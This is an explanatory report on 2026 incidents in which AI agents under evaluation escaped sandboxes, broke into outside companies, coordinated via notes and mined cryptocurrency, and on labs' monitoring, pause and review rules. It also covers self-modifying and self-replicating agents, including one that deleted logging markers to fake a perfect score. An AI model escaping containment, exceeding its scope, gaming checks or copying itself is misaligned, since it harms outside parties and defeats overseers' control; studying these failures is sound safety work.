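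AISI responded much better than OpenAI once it learned of the problem. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The people running the evaluation were reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had also traced an alert to a particular evaluation, but they let the run continue. AISI's clearer evidence probably explains part of the difference. Its staff could see a malicious contribution on a public site, while OpenAI's had seen activity inside the company's own network.

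### Meta, Google and Alibaba

Other companies have had similar problems. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into the systems of three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba ran into the problem earlier, while training an agent called ROME. By their account, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers, and they first took it for an ordinary security problem, such as a bad setting or an outside intruder. They discovered that the agent was responsible only when they compared the times of the alerts with the training records. It had been using their processors to mine cryptocurrency, which no task had called for. OpenAI's security staff similarly interpreted their July outage as a problem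 with infrastructure rather than agents.

### Five causes, and what a reviewer could have seen

Five causes recur in these cases: a wrong assumption about containment, impossible tasks, a lack of live monitoring, warnings that went to the wrong people, and responsibility divided between organisations. Most incidents had at least three of them. A review before the experiment would have helped much more with some of these causes than with others.

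#### Assumptions about containment

Nobody had checked whether the test machines in Anthropic's incidents were really offline. Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The connection was open and the agents needed no special skill to use it, so a reviewer who asked for the result of a connection test would almost certainly have caught the problem.

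OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws in the package service that even the supplier did not know about. No committee would have found those flaws by reading a plan. The restart on 7 July was different because OpenAI by then knew that agents in the same evaluation had taken over the old service, and it was assuming that the repaired one would withstand them. A reviewer who had seen the observations from May and June would have had good reason to refuse the restart, or at least to insist that someone monitor the first day. Reviewing the restart was probably the best chance to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

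AISI knew that its agents were online but misjudged what they would do there. All its other evaluations already used finer network controls, so a reviewer who compared the plans would have noticed that this one was unusual. But AISI also points out that open internet access and disabled classifiers were common in the field, so a reviewer with the same background as the testers might have seen nothing strange.

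#### Impossible tasks

ExploitGym's creators say some of its tasks may be impossible, because the flaw the agent must exploit cannot be exploited. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The longer OpenAI let an agent reason, the more likely it was to join in, and some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than any customer gets.

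The failures were in OpenAI's records before the July runs, so a reviewer could have asked about them. The right response is less obvious. An unsolved task may only be hard, and hard tasks are the ones that show whether a new model has improved, so removing all 198 unsolved tasks would have weakened the test. A reviewer could instead have asked for a way for agents to give up, or for a smaller budget or closer supervision on those tasks.

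The same cause appeared in other experiments. In a number of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without leaving the exercise. Two of Anthropic's July incidents began when an agent could not reach its simulated target. Checking beforehand that each task could be solved would have removed some of the pressure to leave the exercise, but perhaps not all, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

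#### No live monitoring

Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the common failure in these cases was a lack of monitoring. The delay before each organisation understood what its agents had done supports that view.

| Case | When the agents acted | When the organisation understood | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | A security alert about other activity, then contact with Hugging Face |
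| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Staff collecting transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Test logs |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | A general security alert |

No monitor built for the experiment raised the alarm in any of these cases. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since METR found that agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but the researchers made the estimate with hindsight, after tuning their monitors to detect this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught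 the behaviour from its incidents, but the classifiers that supervise its coding product would have blocked only two of the three July cases.

Martin's diagnosis is right about most of the cases, but it does not fully explain OpenAI's. In June a monitoring tool worked, and the people who investigated correctly identified the source. More alerts of the same kind would not have helped unless somebody was prepared to stop the run. A monitor designed to detect attacks might also have missed the police tip, because an automated check could not easily tell it from any other completed form.

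Missing monitoring is nonetheless the easiest of the five causes to catch beforehand. A reviewer only has to ask who or what will watch the run and what they will do if something looks wrong. The reviewer can ask this without understanding the model or finding a flaw in the sandbox. For the Anthropic and OpenAI tests, the truthful answer would have been that nobody would be reading the agents' reasoning as they worked.

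#### Warnings that went nowhere

Each of OpenAI's three warnings went to a different group of people, and the third group needed information that the first two had. The company has since promised to decide who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that this was not clear in July. It also said that its older categories of "safety" and "security" incident did not always fit what agents do. An engineer looking for an intruder and a researcher looking for a badly behaved model may see the same event and report it through different channels, or not report it at all.

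Approval before the run would not have fixed this by itself. It could have helped if the approved plan had, for example, required an immediate halt after any contact between agents in separate runs. To write that rule, someone would have had to imagine agents leaving each other notes. That may have been too much to expect in May, but by late June OpenAI staff had already seen it happen.

#### Responsibility split with a partner

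Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the machines, so each company had only half the information needed to see that the two contradicted each other. Irregular also chose the fictional company's name, which turned out to belong to somebody. A reviewer at Anthropic who saw only the prompt would have approved it, since it was sensible for an offline machine. To catch the error, the reviewer would have needed either to see Irregular's configuration or to have the authority to make Irregular test it.

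AISI designed its own exercise, but it depended on Anthropic and OpenAI for the models and for permission to turn their classifiers off. The labs also had new information about the risk. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. On 25 July, agents in AISI's test, most of them running on an Anthropic model, began approaching real people online. It is unclear whether Anthropic had warned AISI by then. A review done once, before an experiment begins, can't reflect news like this unless someone is responsible for reopening it.

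## What do labs now require before a run may start or restart?

Since April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted rules that apply to individual runs as well as whole models. Most are standing conditions, such as a working monitor or a sandbox with no internet connection. A run that meets them can go ahead without anyone judging whether it is a good idea. The main exception is OpenAI's September guidelines for its largest training runs, which put senior leaders in charge of reviewing each run. For smaller experiments, neither company appears to have named a person who must read and approve the plan.

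### Anthropic's freeze on training environments

Anthropic later said that in the spring its staff were producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that a person had to decide on each one an automated check flagged. An earlier warning came in February, when Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the environments. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning.

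During the month-long freeze that began in April, engineers rebuilt the software behind the environments and wrote a specification that every environment and reward must now meet. Each environment's owners tested and repaired it. A repaired environment then needed a new certification before it could enter another training run. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging from rewards that a model could win by cheating to tasks that did not work.

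There is decent evidence that this kind of checking matters. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, so it provides little evidence of how much damage a few of them do in a mostly sound mix.

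Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Dismissing a flag amounts to granting an exception, and Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for doing so. It did not say how often reviewers wrongly dismissed flags, or whether they worked on the same teams as the owners, who have a reason to call a flag a false alarm when a training run is waiting.

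### Checks before a hacking test

After the July discoveries, Anthropic stopped its hacking tests until it had better containment and monitoring. Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and says that it follows them internally. For a single test, they work roughly like this:

1. The testers verify that the sandbox is sealed. They do this before every evaluation, since a setting that was right last month may have changed.
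2. They have the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to get out, under close human supervision and with no internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
3. They confirm that each task has a solution.
4. They write the scope into the prompt as instructions.
5. They give the same scope to a live monitor, which alerts a human and ends the exercise if the agent goes beyond it.

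The last step addresses a difficulty that OpenAI's on-call staff faced in June. A monitor can identify unauthorized hacking only if it is told which targets the agent may attack. Together, the written scope and the verified sandbox come close to a protocol. But testers perform these checks on their own work, and Anthropic did not describe anyone who reads the results and decides whether the test should proceed.

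When a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the outside evaluator determine together whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This is a better criterion than how likely the agent is to misbehave, which the UK AI Security Institute had misjudged. However, both organisations want the results, which could bias their decision.

Anthropic went further in October, when it suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. That would have prevented the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which the five checks might not have stopped because that agent was meant to be online. But the suspension presumably means Anthropic learns less about how its agents behave on the live web, where customers use them.

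In August, Anthropic was building a control to prevent accidental use of weaker protections. It should catch a forgotten setting or a copied script. But some research needs reduced safeguards, so someone will presumably need to be able to override the control. Whoever can do that will have considerable influence over risky experiments, and Anthropic did not say who it would be.

### Which OpenAI runs need a monitor

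Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers any use of the model with tools.

The monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The sequence matters as much as any single action because an agent can take a series of harmless-looking steps toward something nobody would have approved.

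This rule would probably have covered the July runs, since OpenAI describes the main model behind them as comparable in scale to Sol. But the rule applies only to models at or above a certain level of capability, and OpenAI had underestimated that model. Someone has to decide whether a new research model is Sol-level before anyone knows how capable it is. It would be safer to treat an untested model as Sol-level until evaluations show otherwise.

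OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, not 20% of all the company's compute. Inference means running a model rather than training it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored a third of its inference compute, for example, monitoring would add about 7% to the total compute used for inference. OpenAI says the figure varies a lot from one workload to another.

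In addition to monitoring, OpenAI has security requirements, and it applies the strictest ones to work with Astra, its cyber models and all other cyber-related workloads. It designed the new network controls so that a break-in at one workload or supporting service would not, by itself, open a path to the internet, as a break-in at the shared package service could have before. On 18 August OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them, starting with safety and alignment research, to environments that met the new standard.

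### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive.

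In the worst case, agents could keep working for about an hour after the system first detected them, long enough to post nearly 600 messages at the average rate of July's message board. That is still much less than the week or more OpenAI took to understand the attack on Hugging Face.

The rule mainly changes the burden of proof. In June, on-call staff traced an alert to real activity by agents and let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause the run, because they could hardly have called that alert a false positive.

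In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) described the rule as triggering an automatic pause. In August, OpenAI itself wrote only that it expected the responders to act. The company has since moved toward automation. Its September guidelines, as 卜 reported, call for a training run to pause by itself if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert before a deadline. People would still have to decide whether to clear the alert, which is much harder than acknowledging it. By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models offline and automatically stopping the work if a monitor detected that a model had reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

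OpenAI also built a central off switch, which *Control Room* describes as connected to every research workload that runs a model. It stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and it also stops the output if the system itself fails. If it works as described, it is a big improvement on the ten days that OpenAI needed in July. But the 35 seconds start only after someone or something decides to stop the run, and in June the delay came from making that decision.

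It is less clear who has the authority to stop a run, because OpenAI named nobody when it promised clearer rules in August. Three teams share the duty to pause after a severe alert, but OpenAI did not explain what happens if they disagree. It eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would settle who stops a run but not who may restart it.

### Restarting after a stop

The fullest public account of a restart, from a milder case, is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had given a limited number of staff access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one trial, researchers told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public competition it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox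 and posted them there. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already seen the idea and used it in their own entries.

After several such incidents, OpenAI paused internal access. Staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. They also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Before restoring access, they replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, several weeks before it published its account on 20 July.

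This was a reasonable way to decide on a restart because it tested the fix against the actual problem. The evidence is still thin, because there were few replays and OpenAI acknowledges that a replayed model does not always repeat the action that caused concern. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It did nothing because it timed out, so its rating seems to have depended partly on luck.

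When this monitor pauses a session, the user can review what happened and let the model continue if it was a false alarm. That may be sensible for an engineer whose agent has only deleted the wrong file, but it gives the restart decision to the person who most wants the work finished. OpenAI was closely supervising this model in roughly the same weeks that the company ran ExploitGym without chain-of-thought monitoring, so the gap in July came at least partly from the company's choice of where to use such tools.

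The restarts after the break-ins were larger. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held its largest planned run for longer, until smaller runs could provide evidence about the model's behaviour and the new safeguards. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, then resumed most of them with a new classifier, which it had adapted to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. At the end of August, Anthropic was still holding back some environments until a person had reviewed them, and others until an improved classifier was ready. This is slower than restarting everything at once, but it focuses human review on the riskiest environments.

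The escapes continued despite new controls. Zinner (2026), in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, describes an OpenAI incident on 20 September in which a research model sent questions to a public chatbot from a sandbox meant to keep it offline. The sandbox had failed again, though the questions were harmless in themselves, mostly clues to a blogger's identity.

Reports differ on whether OpenAI then stopped training. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported on 28 September that the company was holding back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day, a Chinese news report, *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (IT之家, 2026), said that OpenAI had paused training of its latest model, which may be a garbled account of the same announcement. OpenAI's October post on its training environments has a section on resuming frontier training, so some training had evidently stopped,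 but this could refer to the run on hold since August.

The October post also describes a useful condition for restarting, which is to have OpenAI's strongest models attack the company's own containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Finding these weaknesses on purpose, with people ready to fix them, is much better than learning of them from another company, although this testing cannot show that none are left.

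In all these cases the lab decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Zinner asks whether a lab that has lost control of a model should make that decision alone. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the commitments OpenAI made to state attorneys general when it restructured cover decisions such as how quickly its staff resumed testing in July, and that its controlling nonprofit must answer for that decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. OpenAI's August pause was ad hoc in this sense, because the company chose its length and the conditions for ending it after the emergency had begun, when nobody outside could have known them in advance.

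### A safety case for the largest runs

OpenAI's September guidelines come closest to setting out what a lab requires before a run may start or restart. OpenAI says it aspires to a full, evidence-based safety case, but admits that an AI lab cannot yet be as rigorous as the aviation or nuclear industries. For each frontier reinforcement learning run, the team would have to explain how it is training the model to behave well and how it is containing and monitoring the model.

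According to 卜, someone from another team then checks the argument for flaws, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report covering both. The training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. In their performance reviews, the leaders responsible for the run are also held accountable for the safety case and any incident response. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have access to the document.

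This is experiment-level review. People consider the whole plan before the run starts, someone is assigned to argue against it, and a single reviewer can reject it. If staff discover a new security hole or anything else that may undermine the case, the decision can be reopened, and a plan for pausing all the affected training takes effect. Such a rule might have prevented the restart of 7 July, but only if the people deciding had also known about the message board.

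OpenAI's guidelines have two large limitations. The company was still putting them into practice when it published them, and they cover frontier training runs, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face began with an evaluation.

### What automated checks and reviewers each miss

| Requirement | What it can catch | Main cost | Who can make an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training environments (Anthropic) | Tasks that are broken or reward cheating | A month's freeze, then continuing review | A reviewer who dismisses a flag |
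| Verified sandbox for hacking tests (Anthropic) | A connection that testers believe is closed | Set-up time before each evaluation | Anthropic and the outside tester together, if a test needs the internet |
| Compulsory monitoring (OpenAI) | Out-of-bounds actions during a run | About 20% of the monitored inference compute | Nobody named |
| The 30-minute rule (OpenAI) | Alerts that staff would otherwise leave open | Interrupted runs | Responders who find the alert false |
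| Safety case (OpenAI) | A weak argument for a whole training run | Delay and senior staff's time | Nobody, if one reviewer objects |

Automated checks work best on questions with definite answers, such as whether a sandbox can reach the internet. A program can test this before every run, and boredom and deadlines don't affect the result. People are better at noticing that the plan itself is odd, for instance that an agent will encounter forms that real people rely on. But people are slow, and they can judge badly when there are too many flags to review, as the wrongly dismissed environments show.

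The two kinds of check depend on each other, because most automated alerts end with a person deciding what they mean. A monitor that raised a false alarm in one run in a thousand would have raised about 141 over the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review, and each could have interrupted a test. Staff who have cleared a hundred false alarms may check the next alert less carefully. In response, OpenAI has been tuning the monitor on its long-running model to interrupt people less often, while Anthropic is making flags on its training environments harder to dismiss. Either approach could be right, depending on how many of the alarms are real, and neither company gave that figure.

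The rules for testing how well a new model can break into computers are now much stricter than they were in June. At OpenAI the test needs strong isolation and, if the model is capable enough, a live monitor. At Anthropic it needs a verified sandbox, solvable tasks and a written scope as well. These conditions would probably have prevented most of the summer's break-ins or cut them short. But researchers can still choose a helpful-only model, a huge reasoning budget and ten thousand parallel runs, as long as each run meets the conditions. Neither company has said that a second person must ask whether the experiment needs a setup like that.

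## How can a lab approve an experiment in which the agent changes itself?

A lab approves an experiment as described in its plan, but a self-modifying agent can stop matching that description partway through the run. Although a sealed sandbox and a live monitor help however much the agent changes, the reviewer's estimate of what the agent can do and how it is likely to behave may be out of date within a week.

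"Changing itself" can mean several things, and each gives a reviewer a different problem.

- Editing its own software: the model inside the agent stays the same, but the agent rewrites the prompts, tools and code around it. The reviewer has to judge versions that don't exist yet.
- Training a successor: the agent runs the training that produces a new model, which may be more capable than anything the lab has tested.
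- Copying itself: the agent need not change at all, but there are soon more of them, in more places. What matters is whether anyone can find and stop every copy.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The clearest published example of an agent editing its own software comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. The system is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical idea for a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the researchers had their system make a change and test it.

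They started with one simple coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The system then repeated a loop:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its code, which produces a new agent.
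4. The system tests the new agent on 10 benchmark tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves, for example, more precise editing tools and a way to make several attempts and choose the best. The underlying model never changed, so a reviewer who looked only at the model would have missed all of this improvement.

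The final agent also worked with other models. It scored 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the original agent scored 19% with the same model. Approval for one model is therefore weak evidence of how the same software will behave with a newer one.

### A perfect score from a cheat

The researchers also tried using the loop to make agents more reliable. In long sessions, Claude sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text instead of using the tool, including passing results for tests it had never run. To measure this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log for every real tool call. A separate checker searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call.

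One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually reducing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker had nothing to detect.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. But the agent could still edit the code that contained the markers. Anything that measures or stops a self-modifying agent should be somewhere the agent can't change it. The researchers suggest exploring whether one part of the system could be made unmodifiable, so that it could evaluate and halt the rest.

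In this case, a person who approved each new version by looking only at the scores would have chosen the one that cheated. The change was short, though, and a person who read it alongside the instructions would probably have caught the cheating.

Every agent ran in a sandbox with a time limit and limited network access. The researchers monitored the agents' scores and code changes, and the archive let them trace or undo any modification. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour. They are confident their work was always safe but think scaled-up versions could be unsafe. That seems reasonable given the models they used.

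A reviewer should have noticed that the paper's safety section confines the changes to the agent's own Python code, while its ethics statement also includes "evaluation harnesses", the software that runs the tests. This may just be loose wording, but the most important thing to settle before approving such an experiment is probably whether the agent is allowed to edit its own test.

According to the ethics statement, the work involved no human subjects or personal information and so did not require IRB approval. Neither that statement nor the paper's safety discussion mentions any other committee.

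### Hyperagents: more of the system becomes editable

The original machine could rewrite its code but not the step that determined what kind of improvement to look for. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit. A hyperagent combines the agent that does the task with the agent that proposes changes, and it can edit both. Its initial instruction was to modify any part of the codebase. Jenny Zhang, the first author of both papers, did the *Hyperagents* work during an internship at Meta.

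The hyperagents' accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from zero to 71% on unseen papers, although the zero is misleading because the first agent failed to give answers in the required format. The hyperagents also got better at improving agents. When the researchers moved the evolved improvement code to a new task, grading mathematics solutions, it produced much better graders within 50 rounds than the original code did. So a lab that approves a self-improvement loop for one harmless task may end up with software that speeds up a different loop, which nobody has reviewed.

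The hyperagents' own notes show how quickly their behaviour can change. In one run, version 55 accepted 25% of the papers and version 66 accepted 94%. The agent wrote a note about the problem and, less than three minutes later, another describing a fix, so a person reviewing that run once a day would have seen neither note.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues are unusually clear about what the agent could not edit. They kept the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model and the number of rounds fixed, partly for safety and partly to prevent cheating. In the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing which agents would produce the next generation, but in a further trial they let the agents rewrite it. The agents' rules did somewhat better than random choice and somewhat worse than the researchers' own, though neither difference was statistically significant. Their account of this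 trial mentions no additional precautions, and a reviewer might well have treated it as a new experiment, since it let the agents edit something that had been fixed.

The containers had no general access to outside networks, and the researchers logged every prompt, tool call and code change. However, the command tool's description, which the agent sees, says that it has no internet access but can use a mirror of common software packages. Because OpenAI's agents escaped through an in-house package service in 2026, a reviewer would now want to know what that mirror could reach. The wording may be boilerplate, and nothing suggests that anything got out of Meta's containers.

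The paper's safety sections describe human oversight throughout the experiments but no committee review.

### Palisade's agent that copied itself

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had agents break into deliberately vulnerable machines and install a working copy of a model there. Most tests ran in containers on the researchers' own server. The prompt named the target so that the agent would attack only what the researchers had prepared.

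For the final demonstration, the researchers rented four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one prompt to an agent on the first machine and did not intervene again. The agent spread to the other three machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy starting the next. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was fully working and could have gone on to attack more targets.

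Limiting the demonstration to three hops was sensible, and the researchers controlled every machine involved. But approval for the container tests should not have automatically covered the demonstration, even though the agent's task was the same. A mistake in the containers would probably have stayed on one server. In the demonstration, the agents worked across public networks, and safety depended heavily on their attacking only the machine named in the prompt.

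Even the containers used in the tests evidently had some route to the internet. Air and colleagues describe the network between the containers as isolated, but some agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face, without being prompted to, instead of copying it from the host. This access may have been intentional, but the word "isolated" would have misled a reviewer.

Copying also weakens stop authority. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, so an agent could make one or two more in the hour that could pass under OpenAI's alert rule. The company's off switch presumably would not stop a copy running on somebody else's computer.

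The paper's main text does not mention review by a committee.

| Experiment | What the agent could change | What stayed fixed | What ended the run | Committee review reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code and tools | The model and the rule for choosing parents | A set number of rounds | None; the paper says IRB approval was not required |
| Hyperagents | Its own code, including the code that proposes changes | The model, the evaluator and the tasks | A set number of rounds | None in the safety sections |
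| Palisade's four-machine run | The number and location of its copies | The model and the prompt | The researchers, after three hops | None in the main text |

These papers describe how the sandbox worked but don't identify who agreed that it was good enough. A manager or a security team may have approved the work anyway, since researchers seldom mention approvals in a paper.

### What the self-improvement thresholds measure

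Labs have rules about AI that improves AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its High threshold at a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model reaches the Critical threshold when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would judge that this had happened if it saw either a superhuman research agent or a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

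These thresholds measure how much a model speeds up a company, so a researcher can't use them to decide whether a particular loop may start. The test based on the pace of progress needs months of results, so it works only in hindsight. A loop can also go wrong far below either threshold. The agent that removed the markers ran on a 2024 model, which was nowhere near automating OpenAI's research. And a model above the High threshold could safely run a small loop, such as one that only rewords its own prompts, in a well-sealed sandbox.

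A threshold set for another risk may incidentally cover an agent that changes itself. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so a self-modifying agent built on it would have to meet strict security requirements. The same agent built on a weaker model might not have to.

These policies now give less prominence to models copying themselves. OpenAI lists a model's ability to survive and replicate on its own as a research category, meaning the company studies it but has set no threshold for it. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. Meanwhile, in the paper's own tests, the success rate for copying a model rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months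 later. Both copied another company's openly available model because neither had access to its own weights, the numbers that training produces. The tests used easy targets, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen on real networks, but they suggest that a reviewer should not rely on an approval given for last year's model.

### Training a successor, a little at a time

A lab is more likely to hand over the work of training a new agent piece by piece than to have an agent train its own replacement from start to finish, which would be easy to recognise as a special case. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure counts the time that agents spend running, so it is only weak evidence of how much they achieve, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026)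 describes it as three days of research output.

OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, but it doesn't specify who approves an individual run. Kahn also reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who intervenes can notice something odd, but may not consider whether the agent should continue when the aim is only to get it unstuck.

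OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little human help. Before it gets there, it will have made thousands of smaller decisions about what agents may do, and probably none of them will look like the decision to let AI improve itself.

### Four minimum safeguards

In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a red line: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that nobody had made clear what would count as meaningful approval. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. It recommends four safeguards for developers of the most capable models:

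1. Understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when agents do most of that work.
2. Be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. Quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research.
4. Have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing critical AI software.

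Developers should have the first two in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where giving up agents would reduce a lab's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. The other two should be ready before agents can rapidly bring AI to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues present these thresholds as aids to communication, not triggers for action, and warn that most of the necessary preparation takes more than two years.

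Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI wants AI companies to be required to publish their progress toward recursive self-improvement. That would help, but it would not replace promptly warning a government about a specific danger. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

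The safeguards are goals for a whole company, so they do not specify what approval means. But the second one implicitly depends on approval, because a lab can recognise an unauthorised training run only if it has a record of which runs somebody authorised.

### Approval that runs out

If a researcher wants to run something like the Darwin Gödel Machine on a new, unreleased model, a reviewer could approve a limited amount of change to the agent. Approving "a self-improving agent" would be nearly meaningless, because the phrase covers almost anything the agent might become.

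The plan would start by listing what the agent may edit. Prompts, tools and the order of its working steps might be allowed. The evaluator, the logs that people read, the time limits and the network settings would be off limits. The lab should store those parts where the agent has no permission to write. Instructions alone can fail, as they did with the agent that deleted its markers after being told not to change them.

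The lab can also require checkpoints, where the loop pauses until a person has looked at the latest changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce 80 agents on SWE-bench, roughly one every four hours, and a competent engineer could read every change at that pace. Review would be much harder with an agent that modifies itself in the middle of a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools as it works. Such an agent has no gap between versions, so the lab would have to add pauses or review the whole task as a unit.

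The reviewer at a checkpoint needs to read the changes as well as the scores, because a high score can come from cheating. Requiring every version to beat its parent would damage the research, since the best agent on SWE-bench descended from two versions that had scored worse than their parents. If the reviewer rejects a version, they would also have to remove any descendants that inherited the bad change. It may already have spread to several, because the archive can branch from any earlier agent.

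A budget limits how far the agent can get between checkpoints. A cap on computing power or money would be harder to get around than a cap on the number of rounds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that their agents could use more or fewer model calls within a round, up to a time limit, and suggest that an agent could run an entire evolutionary search inside a single round. For an agent that copies itself, the budget should list the machines it may use and set a maximum number of copies, and someone should show before the experiment starts that they can shut down each copy.

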